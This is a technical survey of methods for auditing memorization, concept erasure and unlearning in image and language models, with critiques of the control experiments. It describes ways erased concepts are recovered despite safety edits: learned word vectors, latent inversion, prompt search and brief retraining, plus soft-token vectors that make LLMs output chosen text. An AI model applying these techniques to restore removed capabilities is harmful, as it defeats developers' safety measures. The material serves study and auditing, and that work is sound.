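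Repeating an image in the training data makes a model much more likely to reproduce it. Ma and colleagues experimented with 2,500 celebrity faces, of which they repeated 250. Random sampling recovered none of the 250 when each appeared once, 65 when each appeared five times, and 237 when each appeared ten times. But if many copies of a photograph circulate online, a successful inversion can only support a claim that the model stored the photograph. It can't show which copy the developers used, such as the one on the photographer's own website.

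Duplicates that appear in both the training set and the held-out set can also hide memorization, so an auditor should remove near-copies of training pictures from the held-out set before comparing errors.

Widely copied designs cause a similar problem for parts of pictures. Webster found that models often reproduce a training picture largely intact but change one element, and he calls such a reproduction a template verbatim. For example, a shop might use one photograph of a phone case to show hundreds of patterns. A model that memorized this template could reconstruct most of a product picture it had never seen. Webster extracted such templates even from models whose developers had removed duplicates, probably because a filter for whole-picture copies can miss pictures that differ in one prominent part.

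A single score for the whole picture may count a new pattern as memorized when the model has memorized only the template, or miss a copied template because the pattern differs. Kowalczuk and colleagues therefore also scored the foreground and background of template pictures separately. After NeMo and a 50-step search, 23% of the pictures counted as reproduced when scored as a whole, and 35% when scored on the foreground alone. An owner who wants to know about one particular phone case should compare only the region with its pattern, and run the same search on new patterns in the same template.

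## Testing whether an erased concept is still in the model

A developer who doesn't want an image model to draw churches could delete every church from the training set and start again, but retraining a large model is very expensive. Concept erasure changes the finished model instead, usually by changing how it responds to a word. One well-known method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), retrains the network so that its noise prediction for the prompt "church" moves toward

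ε_new(z_t, church) = ε(z_t) − η · [ε(z_t, church) − ε(z_t)]

The predictions on the right come from the original model, ε(z_t) is its prediction with an empty prompt, and η sets the strength of the erasure. The bracket is the change that the word "church" makes to the prediction. After erasure, the word shifts the prediction in the opposite direction, which pushes the picture away from churches.

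Unified Concept Editing (UCE) erases a concept by calculating new weights for the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture. Gradient ascent trains the whole network to do badly on the concept. STEREO, one of the most resistant methods, searches for unusual prompts that still produce the concept and trains the model against them.

The usual test is to prompt the model for a church after the concept has been erased, then check the image with a classifier. But *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model given a meaningless prompt, such as "asdf hjasfk", also produces a coherent picture of something else. A model could therefore pass the test either because it can no longer draw churches or because it can still draw them but no longer connects them with the word. Distinguishing these cases requires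 an input other than the word "church".

### Replacing the word with a learned vector

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested seven erasure methods with a made-up word. They kept the erased model's weights fixed and adjusted the vector that represents the word until the model's noise predictions fitted 30 example pictures for an object or six for a painting style. They then generated 500 new pictures with the made-up word and counted how many a classifier recognized.

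After erasure with ESD, the prompt "church" produced a recognizable church in 0.8% of pictures, while the learned vector produced one in 87.4%. Before erasure, the word produced one in 79.6%. For tench, a freshwater fish, the learned vector raised the rate from 0.3% to 59.7%. But after Forget-Me-Not, another erasure method, neither the word nor the vector produced any churches. Averaged over ten objects and the five methods that change the model's weights, learned vectors raised the rate from 3.5% to 50%.

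The other two methods don't change the weights and only steer sampling away from a concept. The concept is certainly still in those models, so they show what a positive result looks like. Learned vectors produced the objects in 76% and 80% of the pictures from these models.

For painting styles, 50 people used a five-point scale to rate how well each picture matched an artist's real work. Pictures from the models with erased styles averaged 1.31, and the learned vectors raised the average to 3.7.

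A learned vector is a much more restricted input than a starting latent. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, it has 768 numbers, while a starting latent has 16,384. It also has to work from random starting latents, so it can't simply store one image of a church. But it might still get a model that was never trained on churches to generate one by combining features the model did learn, such as towers and pointed windows.

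Lu and colleagues compared learned vectors with several other tests on ten objects, including churches and tench, and three painting styles. One of their tests adds extra random noise after every denoising step, which lets the picture wander further from its usual path. They run it several times and keep the picture that best matches the concept. These are the percentages of pictures in which a classifier recognized the erased concept, with the rate for unrelated concepts in the last column:

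| Erasure method | Ordinary prompt | Learned vector | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6 | 65.9 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD, whole network | 1.0 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

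The extra-noise test is weaker than the learned-vector test, but its successes are easier to interpret. The random noise contains no information about churches, and choosing the best of 100 pictures would add less than 7 bits, far too little to specify a church. When a church appears, it must therefore have come from the model. Even an ordinary sampler that adds fresh noise at each step brought the concept back in 13% to 21% of pictures for UCE and the two versions of ESD, whereas deterministic sampling almost never did.

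UCE and ESD mostly cut the link between the word and the picture. Gradient ascent and STEREO seem to remove more, but they also damage the model's ability to draw other things. Lu and colleagues still found individual cases in which extra noise brought a church back from these models after both learned vectors and a search for prompts had failed. A low score on one test therefore does not prove that the concept is gone.

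### Looking for a starting latent

Rusanovsky and colleagues tested nine erasure methods by inversion. They hypothesized that a model without a concept should have no likely latent that produces a good picture of it. They covered six concepts, including churches, tench, parachutes and Van Gogh's style, but did not test every method on every concept. They inverted each picture with ReNoise, giving the model the picture's caption as a prompt.

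Average PSNR was above 25 decibels for every method and every concept. To judge the latents, they compared the negative log-likelihoods (NLLs) of the erased concept's latents with those of random draws, and divided the result by the same comparison for ordinary photographs from MS-COCO:

relative distance = EMD(NLLs for the erased concept, NLLs of random draws) / EMD(NLLs for ordinary photographs, NLLs of random draws)

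The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the average amount the scores in one group would have to shift to match the other group's distribution. A relative distance of 1 means pictures of the erased concept have latents about as typical as those of other pictures. A successful erasure should give a much larger number, and Rusanovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up example that scores 43. The largest value they report is 2.49, for parachutes after ESD (their detailed results give 2.43). They conclude that current methods do not remove concepts from models.

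They also ran the same tests on the unaltered model, and those results make the conclusion less secure:

| Concept | PSNR, erased models | PSNR, unaltered model | Relative distance, erased models | Relative distance, unaltered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churches | 28.71 to 28.76 | 28.71 | 1.78 to 2.17 | 2.06 |
| Tench | 31.41 | 31.41 | 0.42 to 1.03 | 0.52 |
| Parachutes | 32.33 to 32.50 | 32.47 | 1.77 to 2.43 | 2.17 |
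| Van Gogh | 27.27 to 27.61 | 27.61 | 1.18 to 1.77 | 1.76 |

The erased models score about the same as the unaltered one, as one would expect if erasure had left the concept in place. But on tench, seven erased networks and the unaltered one have the same PSNR to a hundredth of a decibel, even though the erasure methods changed their weights in different ways. This suggests the limit on PSNR comes from something they share, probably the VAE, and that PSNR would barely change whatever the developers had erased.

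The relative distance has problems too. Rusanovsky and colleagues treat a value below 1 as a sign that something is wrong with the model, yet the unaltered model scores 0.52 on tench. For parachutes, ESD moved the latents about 15% closer to random draws than they were in the unaltered model. ESD still had the largest relative distance, but only because the latents of ordinary photographs moved 24% closer. The measure depends on the choice of comparison pictures at least as much as on the erasure.

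The search for ten distinct latents per picture, run on five pictures of each concept, gives weaker results. For churches, the average cosine distance between the latents was about 0.62, compared with about 1 for independent random latents. Churches and Van Gogh paintings were both reconstructed at only about 23 decibels. The relative distance in this test reached 6.57, for Van Gogh's style after ESD, but it was 4.89 even for the unaltered model.

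### The scrambled church

Rusanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that inversion may be too powerful a tool for this purpose. To check, they cut a picture of a church into small square patches, shuffled them and inverted the result with a model from which churches had been erased. The shuffled image's latent had an NLL of 23,890, compared with 23,050 for the intact church.

Measured against random latents (mean 23,250, standard deviation 90), the two scores are:

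intact church: (23,050 − 23,250) / 90 = −2.2 standard deviations
scrambled church: (23,890 − 23,250) / 90 = +7.1 standard deviations

The intact church's latent has a norm of 126.4 and the scrambled one's 132.9, while a typical random draw has a norm of 128. About 3% of random draws would be as far from the average as the intact church's latent, but practically none would be as far as the scrambled one's, even though the difference in norm looks small. The reconstruction of the scrambled picture was also much less faithful, at 15 decibels compared with 26.3 for the intact one.

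The method does distinguish a normal picture from a very strange one. But the test used only one picture, and shuffling its patches added sharp edges between them, so the method may be detecting extra detail rather than unfamiliar content. The control also shows only what happens when the target is not a church, while the audit is meant to test what happens when the model has no concept of a church.

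When Rusanovsky and colleagues put the reconstructed patches back in order, a classifier no longer recognized a church. But CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a caption, scored the picture's similarity to the word "church" only 10% lower than before. The model had preserved much of the picture's content even though it had surely never learned the shuffled arrangement of patches.

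### Inversion with an empty prompt

Xiang and colleagues designed TINA, published in early 2026, to test for an erased concept without using text. It inverts a picture of the concept into a latent, then regenerates the picture from that latent, using an empty prompt for both steps. Classifier-free guidance has no effect because the two predictions it combines are identical.

Their reason for avoiding the word was that plain DDIM inversion fails when the prompt names the erased concept, since the erased model's altered response to the word spoils the reconstruction. (Rusanovsky and colleagues used captions and still got accurate reconstructions, perhaps because ReNoise corrects more of the error.) An empty prompt avoids this problem, but in their tests plain DDIM inversion was then too inaccurate to rebuild the target faithfully. TINA therefore refines each latent by gradient descent until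 it satisfies the exact inversion equation as closely as possible. It reduces

L_fp = ‖C₁ · z_(t−1) + C₂ · ε(z_t, t) − z_t‖²

Unlike fixed-point iteration, gradient descent doesn't require the repeated estimates to converge by themselves.

Other researchers had already found that inversion with an empty prompt defeats erasure. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, compared three erasure methods on ten kinds of animals and vehicles, with 150 pictures of each. An object detector decided whether the erased object was in the new picture. These are the percentages in which it was:

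| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Vector learned on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Latent from DDIM inversion of the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

Receler trains the model to resist adversarial prompts. This training helped against learned vectors but not against inversion. Weng and colleagues conclude that the erasure methods disrupt the alignment between text and images without fully erasing concepts.

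### What happens with an untrained network

In *TINA+*, published in August 2026, Xiang and colleagues ran the missing control. They replaced the trained diffusion network with one whose weights were random, and inverted 50 pictures of Taylor Swift and 50 pictures in Van Gogh's style. Every recognizable result is therefore a false positive. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the singer or the style:

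| Inversion method | Taylor Swift | Van Gogh's style |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DDIM inversion | 86 | 48 |
| TINA, the conference version | 88 | 60 |
| TINA with the first steps replaced by random noise | 60 | 28 |
| TINA+ | 0 | 0 |

A network that had never been trained on images met the earlier tests' standard for containing the concept of Taylor Swift. The more accurate inversion in TINA made such false positives slightly more common.

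A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose that a network always predicts zero noise. The inversion step then reduces to z_t = C₁ · z_(t−1), and multiplying the steps together gives

z_T = √ᾱ_T · z_0

If a network predicts exactly zero, the "starting latent" is the compressed picture with every number made smaller. Sampling multiplies the numbers back up and returns the picture exactly. A randomly initialized network doesn't predict exactly zero, but Xiang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in which the latents shrank during inversion, when adding noise should have made them larger.

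TINA+ therefore adds a penalty for latents that are too small. If D is the number of values in the latent, adding random noise to the compressed picture z_0 gives an expected squared norm, or energy, of

m_t = ᾱ_t · ‖z_0‖² + (1 − ᾱ_t) · D

with variance

v_t = 2(1 − ᾱ_t)² · D + 4ᾱ_t(1 − ᾱ_t) · ‖z_0‖²

The energy score is the number of standard deviations by which the latent differs from this expectation:

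r_t = (‖z_t‖² − m_t) / √v_t

and the penalty is

L_eng = max(0, −r_t − τ)²

where τ is the shortfall that the method tolerates. TINA+ minimizes L_fp plus this penalty. It also replaces the first tenth of the inversion steps with random noise, much as Staniszewski and colleagues did to remove visible structure from latents.

Suppose the compressed picture has an energy of 8,192, half that of a typical random latent. At ᾱ_t = 0.5, the expected energy is 0.5 × 8,192 + 0.5 × 16,384 = 12,288, with a standard deviation of 128. The network that predicts zero would reduce the picture's energy to 4,096, which is 64 standard deviations too low and beyond the tolerance of 10 that Xiang and colleagues chose.

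The control greatly weakens the earlier claims based on reconstruction. Weng and colleagues' rates of 93% to 95% come from essentially the same procedure that produced images of Taylor Swift from a model with random weights in 86% of cases. Weng and colleagues report no untrained control, so their rates can't show that the concepts survived. The same is true of any success of the original TINA.

Rusanovsky and colleagues' results are a little more reliable, because they measured the likelihood of the latents. A latent that had shrunk almost to nothing would have a negative log-likelihood near 15,000, and the intact church's was 23,050. But they didn't test an untrained network either, or establish how often their method gives a false positive.

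TINA+'s own score of 0% also needs some care, because Xiang and colleagues designed the penalty after seeing how the inversion of a random network fails. Testing it on the same kind of network is therefore not an independent check. The penalty is also loose. At the end of the inversion, it allows a norm as low as about 121, well below the typical range, and sets no upper limit, so the scrambled church's latent, with a norm of 133, would incur no penalty. Like the NLL, the penalty doesn't respond to a picture hidden in a latent of normal size.

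### What TINA+ finds in erased models

Applied to erased models, TINA+ succeeds far more often than prompt-based tests when the erasure is strong. The table compares it with UnlearnDiffAtk, the most effective of the five prompt-based tests on average. Each pair of numbers gives the success rate of the prompt search and then of TINA+, in percent:

| Erasure method | Churches | Tench | Van Gogh's style |
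|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 98 / 92 | 100 / 82 | 56 / 70 |
| SPM | 94 / 90 | 88 / 78 | 88 / 74 |
| ESD | 66 / 90 | 46 / 64 | 32 / 60 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8 / 92 | 2 / 80 | 2 / 68 |
| STEREO | 10 / 78 | 2 / 66 | 0 / 46 |

When a prompt can still produce the erased concept, prompt search often works better than inversion. But prompt search almost stops working against AdvUnlearn and STEREO, which train models to resist such prompts, while TINA+ loses much less of its effectiveness. A learned vector also almost stopped working after STEREO, producing a tench in 2% of cases.

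The result also holds for PixArt, an image model with a different architecture from Stable Diffusion's. After Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, ordinary prompts produced none, but TINA+ recovered them in 42 of 50 cases.

All the target pictures for the Stable Diffusion tests came from the unerased Stable Diffusion 1.4, which makes the test easier than it would be with photographs. The unerased model generated each target from a starting latent, and an erased model is usually a slightly modified copy of that model. Generators are also generally better at rebuilding their own output than new pictures, as Webster and colleagues found with GANs. Success on these targets may show that an erased model still resembles the unerased one, and real photographs of churches might give lower rates.

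Weng and colleagues also used generated targets. Rusanovsky and colleagues followed the same collection protocol as TINA+, so their relative distance seems to compare generated churches with real photographs. This is another reason to distrust that measure.

### Surviving concept or detailed instructions?

Xiang and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that erasure cuts the link between word and picture while the visual knowledge remains. The result from the untrained network supports part of this, because it shows that under TINA+'s constraint a network needs to have learned something before it can rebuild the target. But the network may not need to have learned about churches. Any well-trained image model can draw walls, windows and sky, and a latent with 16,384 numbers is large enough to specify how they fit together. In Image2StyleGAN, a generator trained only on faces reconstructed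 cars when the search could adjust enough numbers.

STEREO is the most useful case for comparing these explanations, because tests with learned vectors and extra noise already show that UCE and ESD leave the concept in place. Lu and colleagues also had the unaltered model begin a picture and the STEREO-erased model finish it. When the unaltered model did the first 5 of the 50 steps, the erased concept appeared in 3.2% of finished pictures, averaged over the concepts tested. When it did the first 10, the figure was 21.2%. Extra noise alone gave 1.1%, and TINA+, which specifies the whole picture, gave 66% for tench and 78% for churches.

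The success rate therefore rises with the amount of information about the target in the input. This would be expected if most of the information needed to produce the image came from the latent. But the concept may still be in the model, since more information in the input would also help a model that had kept it. The tests also used different pictures, so the differences between their success rates are only a rough guide to the effect of that information.

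TINA+ gives fairly similar rates for churches after all eight erasure methods, from 78% to 94%, while the prompt search ranges from 4% to 98%. The similar rates may mean that none of the methods affects the models' visual knowledge of churches, or that TINA+ is measuring general drawing ability, which would also give similar rates as long as the models could still draw.

Xiang and colleagues offer one piece of evidence from inside the network. They recorded its internal responses to the latents that TINA+ had recovered for four erased objects. The latents showed little grouping by object, but the responses formed a separate cluster for each. However, each object had its own erased model, so the clusters may simply reflect differences between the four networks. Running all the latents through the same network would remove this problem.

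Another experiment by Weng and colleagues may be more informative than their main result. They inverted the pictures with the unaltered model and gave the latents to the erased models, again with an empty prompt. The object reappeared in 57.3% of pictures with ESD, 95.2% with UCE and 79.0% with Receler.

Here the latents came from the unaltered model, so the inversion could not adapt to the erased network. An untrained network reverses its own inversion, but there is no reason it should reverse another network's. Weng and colleagues didn't test this. UCE's 95.2% with these latents is practically the same as the 94.9% with its own, which suggests that UCE hardly changed how the model generates images when the prompt is empty. ESD's drop from 92.9% with its own latents to 57.3% with these indicates a larger change. This test still can't show that a model without the concept would fail, because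 a latent from the unaltered model may contain a visible outline of the object.

Weng and colleagues propose a defense that also acts on the latent. It locates the part of the picture that corresponds to the erased object and replaces that part of the latent with random noise during generation. For ESD, this reduced the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% without changing any weights. The defense may be useful to a company that controls how people run its model, but it doesn't remove whatever the model had learned.

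The two explanations also have different practical consequences. Someone who inverts a picture of a church already has that picture, so getting it back gives them nothing new, but a learned vector that produces hundreds of different churches restores the ability the developer wanted to remove. An auditor could test recovered latents by blending two of them, as Abdal and colleagues did with faces. If the blends produced convincing new churches, the model would be supplying more than copies of the target pictures.

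### A model that never learned the concept

The best control would be a model trained from scratch in the same way but on images without churches. If TINA+ rebuilt churches with that model about as often as with the erased ones, its high success rates on the erased models would be evidence of general drawing ability. If it rarely succeeded with the control, those rates would be good evidence that the concept had survived. No published study seems to have done this with starting latents.

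Pham and colleagues ran the closest experiment, a small one using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained one diffusion model on all ten digits and another on every digit except zero. For each model, they then searched for a vector that would make it draw a zero. This worked less well for the model trained without zeros, but they show this only with example pictures and give no success rates.

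They made a similar comparison with film characters in the unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.4. As a guide to the model's training data, they searched LAION-5B, a large collection of pictures, and found many of Sonic and Miles Morales but few or none of Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099. Learned vectors worked much better for the first pair. This supports their claim about erased concepts, since a learned vector seems to depend on something the model has already learned. It provides little evidence about starting latents, which have over 20 times as many numbers and can describe a picture in much more detail.

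The film characters suggest a control for TINA+ that needs no new training. An auditor could run TINA+ on the unaltered model with pictures of characters or products that first appeared after the training data was collected. A high success rate would show that the method can rebuild things the model never learned. The pictures should be similar in complexity to the erased concept, and the model under test should not have generated any of them.

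### Restoring a concept by retraining

Another way to look for a surviving concept is to retrain the erased model briefly and see whether the concept returns. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) did this for ten objects and five painting styles erased with ESD and UCE. One of its retraining methods reverses ESD's training formula, so that the concept's name pushes the picture toward the concept again. The other is DreamBooth, a common way to teach a model a particular subject from a few photographs.

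After ESD, a classifier recognized the erased objects in 0.48% of pictures on average. The reversed formula raised this to 76.7%, slightly above the unaltered model's 74.9%, and DreamBooth raised it to 47.0%. Churches went from 4.75% to 74.5% with the reversed formula, and tench from 0% to 72.0%. Results varied more after UCE, where the reversed formula brought churches back in 76% of pictures but tench in only 4.5%. In a timing test on one object, either method took under seven minutes on a single graphics card.

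Liu and Zhang conclude that the erased abilities were dormant. The speed of recovery is a reasonable sign of this, but they didn't compare it with that of a model that never knew the concept. DreamBooth is designed to teach models new subjects, so its success doesn't show that the model already knew the subject. With painting styles, it clearly did more than restore what had been lost. On their measure of similarity to Caravaggio's style, the unaltered model scored 0.226, the model erased with ESD scored 0.099, and the same erased model scored 0.971 after DreamBooth.

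The reversed formula looks like a better test because its training signal comes from a model's own response to the word. But the paper is unclear about which model supplies that signal. According to the text, it is the erased model, yet the formula doesn't use the symbol for the erased weights. If the signal came from the unaltered model, the procedure would teach the erased model about churches again.

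A comparison of learning speeds would settle whether an erased concept is still in the model. Kowalczuk and colleagues made one for memorized pictures by counting the search steps each kind of picture needed. For an erased concept, the auditor would take the erased model and a model trained without the concept, retrain both on the same few pictures of it, and count the steps each needs to draw new examples. If the erased model needed far fewer steps, it had probably kept something of the concept.

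## How one learned input vector makes a language model output a chosen text

The random draws used to sample text from a language model play a role similar to that of an image generator's latent, which a language model lacks. One way to sample is to lay the possible next tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs the token whose stretch contains it. The prompt and the draws together determine the text.

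Inverting this process needs no search. The auditor goes through the target text and, for each token, picks any number in that token's stretch. This works for every text with a non-zero probability, so success says nothing about the model. (Some samplers discard improbable tokens, which puts some texts out of reach.)

What does vary is how precisely the auditor has to choose the draws. Singling out a stretch of length p takes about −log₂ p bits, and the bits add up over the text:

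cost(y) = −log₂ P(y) = −log₂ P(y₁) − log₂ P(y₂ | y₁) − … − log₂ P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose a text has 50 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.9. Each token then takes 0.152 bits to specify, or about 8 bits for the whole text, and about one random run in 194 produces it. If each token has a probability of 0.01 instead, the total is about 332 bits, and the chance of producing the text is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. In both cases, some sequence of random draws produces the text. This is true even for an untrained model that gives all 128,256 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary the same probability, which needs 17 bits per token, or about 848 bits for the text.

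For a language model, the share of draws that lead to a given text is exactly the text's probability, which a program can compute in one pass through the model. This is simpler than for image generators, where the share of latents that lead to a given picture is very hard to estimate.

### Recovering the noise behind a text

Researchers who recover sampling noise usually work with an equivalent procedure, the Gumbel-max trick. The program adds a separate random number to the model's score for each token and outputs the token with the highest total:

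yₜ = arg max over tokens w of [score(w) + noiseₜ(w)]

If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long upper tail, each token wins with exactly its own probability. For example, if the only two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, their scores differ by 4.6. The unlikely token wins when its noise exceeds the other's by more than 4.6, which happens in 1% of draws.

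Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, infer noise that could have produced an observed text. They then alter the model and replay the same noise to see what the altered model would have generated instead. Even narrow changes, such as ones meant to affect only gender, also altered unrelated text. The observed text doesn't have to come from the model. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the idea to student writing and uses the recovered noise to control how closely new text resembles the original.

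Some image generators also produce a picture as a series of tokens, and the same method inverts them. In *Discrete Noise Inversion for Next-scale Autoregressive Text-based Image Editing*, Dao, He and colleagues (2025) point out that the noise is not unique, since any noise that makes the sampler pick the right token will do. The simplest choice gives each right token a huge margin over the others and ignores the model's predictions. Their method keeps the noise closer to what the sampler would normally draw, which makes the picture easier to edit. Here too, both choices are guaranteed in advance to reproduce the picture's tokens perfectly. The method in *Training-Free Text-Guided Image Editing with Visual Autoregressive Model* (2025) stores the tokens and the model's predictions for them instead of recovering the noise.

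Counting the numbers in the input would be very misleading here. Gumbel noise for 50 tokens of Llama 3.1 contains 6.4 million numbers, but for a text that takes 8 bits to specify, almost all of their values are irrelevant.

### Optimizing a vector that matches no word

Greedy decoding has no random draws for the search to choose, so it must change the prompt instead. A language model converts each prompt token into a vector, which has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. The search can replace one of these vectors with a learned input vector.

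Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, used this to find out how much text a single vector can bring out. They put one random vector m in front of the target text and kept all the model's weights fixed. Gradient descent then adjusted the numbers in m to reduce

loss = −Σ log P(yᵢ | m, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

which is the cost of the text when the model has the vector to go on. They allowed 5,000 steps per text, which took up to 20 minutes on one graphics card. Every text got its own vector.

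Their targets came from three sources:

- old books from Project Gutenberg, which were very probably in the models' training data
- fan fiction published after October 2024, when the models already existed
- random sequences of words

For each source they looked for the longest text that the model predicted with over 99% accuracy, and measured how many bits the vector supplied:

| Model | Old books | New fan fiction | Random words |
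|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 tokens, 793 bits | 192 tokens, 777 bits | 139 tokens, 1,108 bits |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 tokens, 2,120 bits | 512 tokens, 2,214 bits | 316 tokens, 2,265 bits |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 tokens, 3,292 bits | 1,024 tokens, 3,355 bits | 460 tokens, 3,383 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 tokens, 4,866 bits | 1,568 tokens, 4,769 bits | 792 tokens, 4,541 bits |

The second figure in each cell is the information gain, the number of bits by which the vector lowers the cost of the text:

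gain = −log₂ P(y) + log₂ P(y | m) = log₂ [P(y | m) / P(y)]

A gain of 4,866 bits means the vector makes the text 2^4,866 times more probable. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gain is nearly the same for all three kinds of text, and the differences between kinds are much smaller than the variation between individual texts.

Each model therefore seems to have a limit on how far one vector can reduce the number of bits needed to encode a text. If a text needs fewer bits than the limit, a vector can make the model output it almost perfectly. If it needs more, the vector reduces the number by about the limit. With a limit of 4,866 bits, a text that needs 6,000 would still need about 1,130. Random text reaches the limit in fewer words because each word is harder to predict.

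The results leave little room for the idea that a successful reconstruction shows familiarity. Llama-3.1-8B could not have seen the fan fiction, and nobody had written the random sequences before the experiment. Pythia gives the cleanest comparison, because its training data is public and includes the collection of old books. Pythia-1.4B nevertheless managed slightly longer passages of fan fiction. (The equal lengths for the Llama models are less exact than they look, since the next length tested after 1,568 was 2,048, but the information gains don't depend on those steps.)

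Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, independently found the same effect. They took 20 passages of 1,000 characters from a blog post recent enough to be absent from the training data. With one learned vector per passage, Llama 3.1 8B reproduced all 20. Llama 3.2 3B reproduced seven, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced one, and GPT-2 reproduced none. These differences can't come from training on the post, so reproducing a text this way is not evidence that a model was trained on it.

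### How much a vector can hold

A counting argument gives a ceiling. If a vector has d numbers of b bits each, it can take at most 2^(d·b) different values, and under greedy decoding each value leads to one text. There are V^L possible texts of L tokens from a vocabulary of V. For every one of them to have its own vector, we need

V^L ≤ 2^(d·b), or L ≤ d·b / log₂ V

An input vector for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. Each token of an arbitrary text takes about 16.97 bits to specify, so one vector can encode at most about 3,860 tokens. A very predictable text can be longer.

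The vector therefore has ample room for the texts in the experiment, since the gain of 4,866 bits is only about 7% of its 65,536 bits. Kuratov and colleagues also found that the text stored as an ordinary string was about 0.8 times the size of the vector. The result can be described as 1,568 tokens from one token when counting inputs, but a real token can carry at most 17 bits, far fewer than the vector.

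The length of text that can be reproduced grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors. Kuratov and colleagues extrapolate that Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce *The Hobbit*, about 120,000 tokens, from 128 vectors. Those vectors would take up about a megabyte, roughly twice the size of the book in plain text, so reproducing the book this way would not be evidence that the model contained it.

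The test is even less informative for shorter passages. At 20 bits per token, a 100-token passage would be harder to predict than tokens picked uniformly at random from the whole vocabulary, yet its 2,000 bits would be under half of Llama-3.1-8B's budget, so practically any 100-token passage should pass.

### An audit of supposedly forgotten text

Developers sometimes try to make a language model forget part of its training data without retraining it from scratch. This is called unlearning, and it raises the same question as concept erasure in image models. Earlier researchers used learned vectors to recover text that a model had supposedly forgotten, and took this as a sign that unlearning had failed.

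Chen, Szyller and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, ran the control that the tests of erased image concepts mostly lack, a model that never learned the material. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. One version of each model had never been trained on TOFU, another had, and seven more had been trained on it and then put through different unlearning methods. For each question, the researchers appended learned vectors and optimized them until the model gave the target answer. If one vector failed, they tried two, then four, up to 16. These are the average numbers of vectors needed:

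| Version | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained, then unlearned (seven methods) | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The Llama 2 column is more reliable because that model came out before TOFU and can't have been trained on its invented authors by accident. With 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, one or two vectors were enough to produce each answer.

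They also tried strings of random characters, which have almost no chance of being in any training set. One vector produced 150 characters and ten produced over 400, the most they had computing time to test.

The number of vectors is a coarse measure because it doubles after each failure and varies widely between questions. A finer measure might still separate the versions. The researchers tried to train a classifier to recognize, from the vector alone, whether a model had been trained on TOFU, but it did not work on the unlearned models. These results don't show that the unlearning succeeded. The researchers note that simply rewording the question defeats most of these unlearning methods. This is much better evidence that the information survived, because a reworded question doesn't contain the answer.

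### Free generation

Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy while giving the model the correct preceding text at each step. When the model predicts token 500, it has the vector and the true first 499 tokens, even if it would have got some of those wrong. In free generation, it has only the vector and its own output, so one early mistake can make the rest of the text diverge from the target.

In one test on Llama-3.1-8B in *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026), average accuracy was 99.1% with the correct text supplied and 0.4% in free generation. Even 99% accuracy over 1,568 tokens allows 15 errors, and at least one nearly always fell on the first or second token. But the gap between the two accuracies depends heavily on the run. In another test on the same model, vectors that reached 99.96% with the correct text supplied reached 40% in free generation, where some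 texts were almost complete and others almost entirely wrong.

They therefore developed a stricter procedure, which first finds a vector that produces the first token of the text, then adjusts it to produce the first two, and so on. It stops when 1,000 steps are not enough to add the next token, or when the total reaches 10,000. On 50 passages from old books, Llama-3.1-8B produced an average of 1,438 tokens without errors, with a standard deviation of 380. So the capacity that Kuratov and colleagues reported is roughly right, even if many of their vectors would have failed in free generation.

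Whether the text is reproduced without errors depends on how it is decoded. The procedure accepts a token as soon as its score is the highest, even by a tiny amount. Free generation adds the same numbers in a different order, and the resulting rounding differences can change which token scores highest. With ordinary decoding, the finished vectors reproduced only about 68% of the text. Repeating the computation in the same form as during training recovered most of the lost accuracy. Alternatively, the search can require each token to score highest by a clear margin. The strictest version gave 100% accuracy with ordinary decoding, but for only 588 tokens on average. An expert witness who relied on such a vector would have to specify the decoding software, or the other side might be unable to reproduce the result.

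### What the vector does to the model

Putting a learned vector for a passage in front of that passage interferes with the model's ordinary processing. Tarasov and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. The model scored 61.9% normally and 40.8% with the vector added, even though the passage was still there to read. Guessing would give 25%. The drop suggests that the vector doesn't work by reminding the model of the text, since one might then expect the model to use the vector as it uses the text itself.

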